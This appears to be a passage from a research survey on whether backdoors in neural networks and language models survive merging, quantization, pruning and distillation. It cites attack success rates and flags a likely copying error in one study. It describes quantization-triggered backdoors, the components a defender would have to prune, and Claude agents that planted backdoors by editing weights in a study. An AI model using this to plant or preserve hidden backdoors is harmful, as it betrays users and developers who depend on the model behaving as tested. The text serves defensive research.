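Backdoors can also affect tasks whose own contributors were clean. The attack success rate (ASR) for house numbers rose from 36% in the clean model to 73% in the first merge. Part of that rise may reflect general damage, because accuracy on ordinary house-number images fell from 96% to 66%. But the second merge, which included more backdoored models, had a higher ASR (89%) despite slightly higher accuracy, so those additional models probably contributed. The texture task showed no such effect.

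Pawlak and colleagues found that adding the weight changes of a second backdoor could strengthen the first. The gain was large when the two backdoors differed only in details such as where the trigger appeared, and smaller when their targets differed. Even the smaller gain is surprising, because under the shared-region explanation, backdoors with different targets should weaken each other. However, these experiments did not scale down the first backdoor's changes, whereas averaging models dilutes the changes from both backdoors.

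The evidence from language models is less clear. Arora and colleagues' five backdoors had the same target, yet averaging the models nearly eliminated most of them. Each model contributed only a fifth of the average, and the researchers did not run a control that averaged one backdoored model with four clean ones trained on the same data. The result doesn't show whether the backdoors strengthened or weakened one another.

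In the most direct test, Yuan and colleagues merged two backdoored language models with different triggers and targets. They report six attack success rates, ranging from 72% to 85%, and conclude that both backdoors survived. But the same six figures appear in the same order as accuracy figures in their table on another defence. This is probably a copying error, so the reported results can't establish whether both backdoors survived.

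### Quantization

Quantization that rounds weights between −1 and 1 to evenly spaced 8-bit values moves each weight by at most about 0.004, because the values are about 0.008 apart. With 4-bit values, the limit is about 0.067. Unlike clean training, rounding does not push the model towards any particular answer, so many of the small errors should cancel out in the model's score for the backdoor's target output.

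Ordinary quantization seems to leave many backdoors intact. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports an attack success rate above 90% in every configuration tested, and backdoors that worked at least 99% of the time at full precision still did so at 8 bits.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in models that process pictures and text. Two Claude models working as agents had planted the backdoors by editing weights directly. In one content-moderation model, the backdoor still worked every time when the model was quantized to 8 or 4 bits, and the model kept at least 98% of its ordinary results. In the other edited moderation models, quantization removed the backdoor but also made the model useless. For example, it might label everything safe. The unedited models still worked after quantization, so the edits had made the weights fragile.

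In a model that reads text in pictures, the backdoor worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits, where the model's ordinary answers also changed badly. Because 4-bit rounding is coarser, this suggests that how a quantizer chooses its values can matter more than how many it has. For instance, a few unusually large edited weights could stretch the range and leave too few values to represent the other weights.

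Attackers can also design backdoors to appear only after quantization. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) tested such backdoors in models of about a billion parameters. The backdoors often failed when the user chose a quantizer the attacker had not planned for. They also lowered the full-precision models' scores on a general-knowledge test by 4 to 7 points, which a careful user might notice.

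### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights or whole components from a model. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a merged Llama 3 8B on 300 clean examples and then pruned every layer at a ratio of 20%. Their backdoor's attack success rate stayed at 100% after both steps.

Pruning can work better when it removes the part of the model that holds the backdoor. Liu and colleagues deleted one component at a time from a backdoored adapter for mathematics. Deleting the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 92.5% to 35% without making the adapter worse at mathematics. Deleting any other component left the rate at 75% or higher. A defender would not normally know which component to delete, and an attacker could put the backdoor somewhere else.

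Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model inherits no weights, so it can learn a backdoor only through those answers. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the answers never show the target behaviour and an ordinary backdoor has no direct way to spread. But a trigger such as a common word or the user's language could easily appear in the prompts. Chen and colleagues also cite their own earlier attack designed for distillation, so ordinary backdoors may again be a poor guide to whether purpose-built ones survive.
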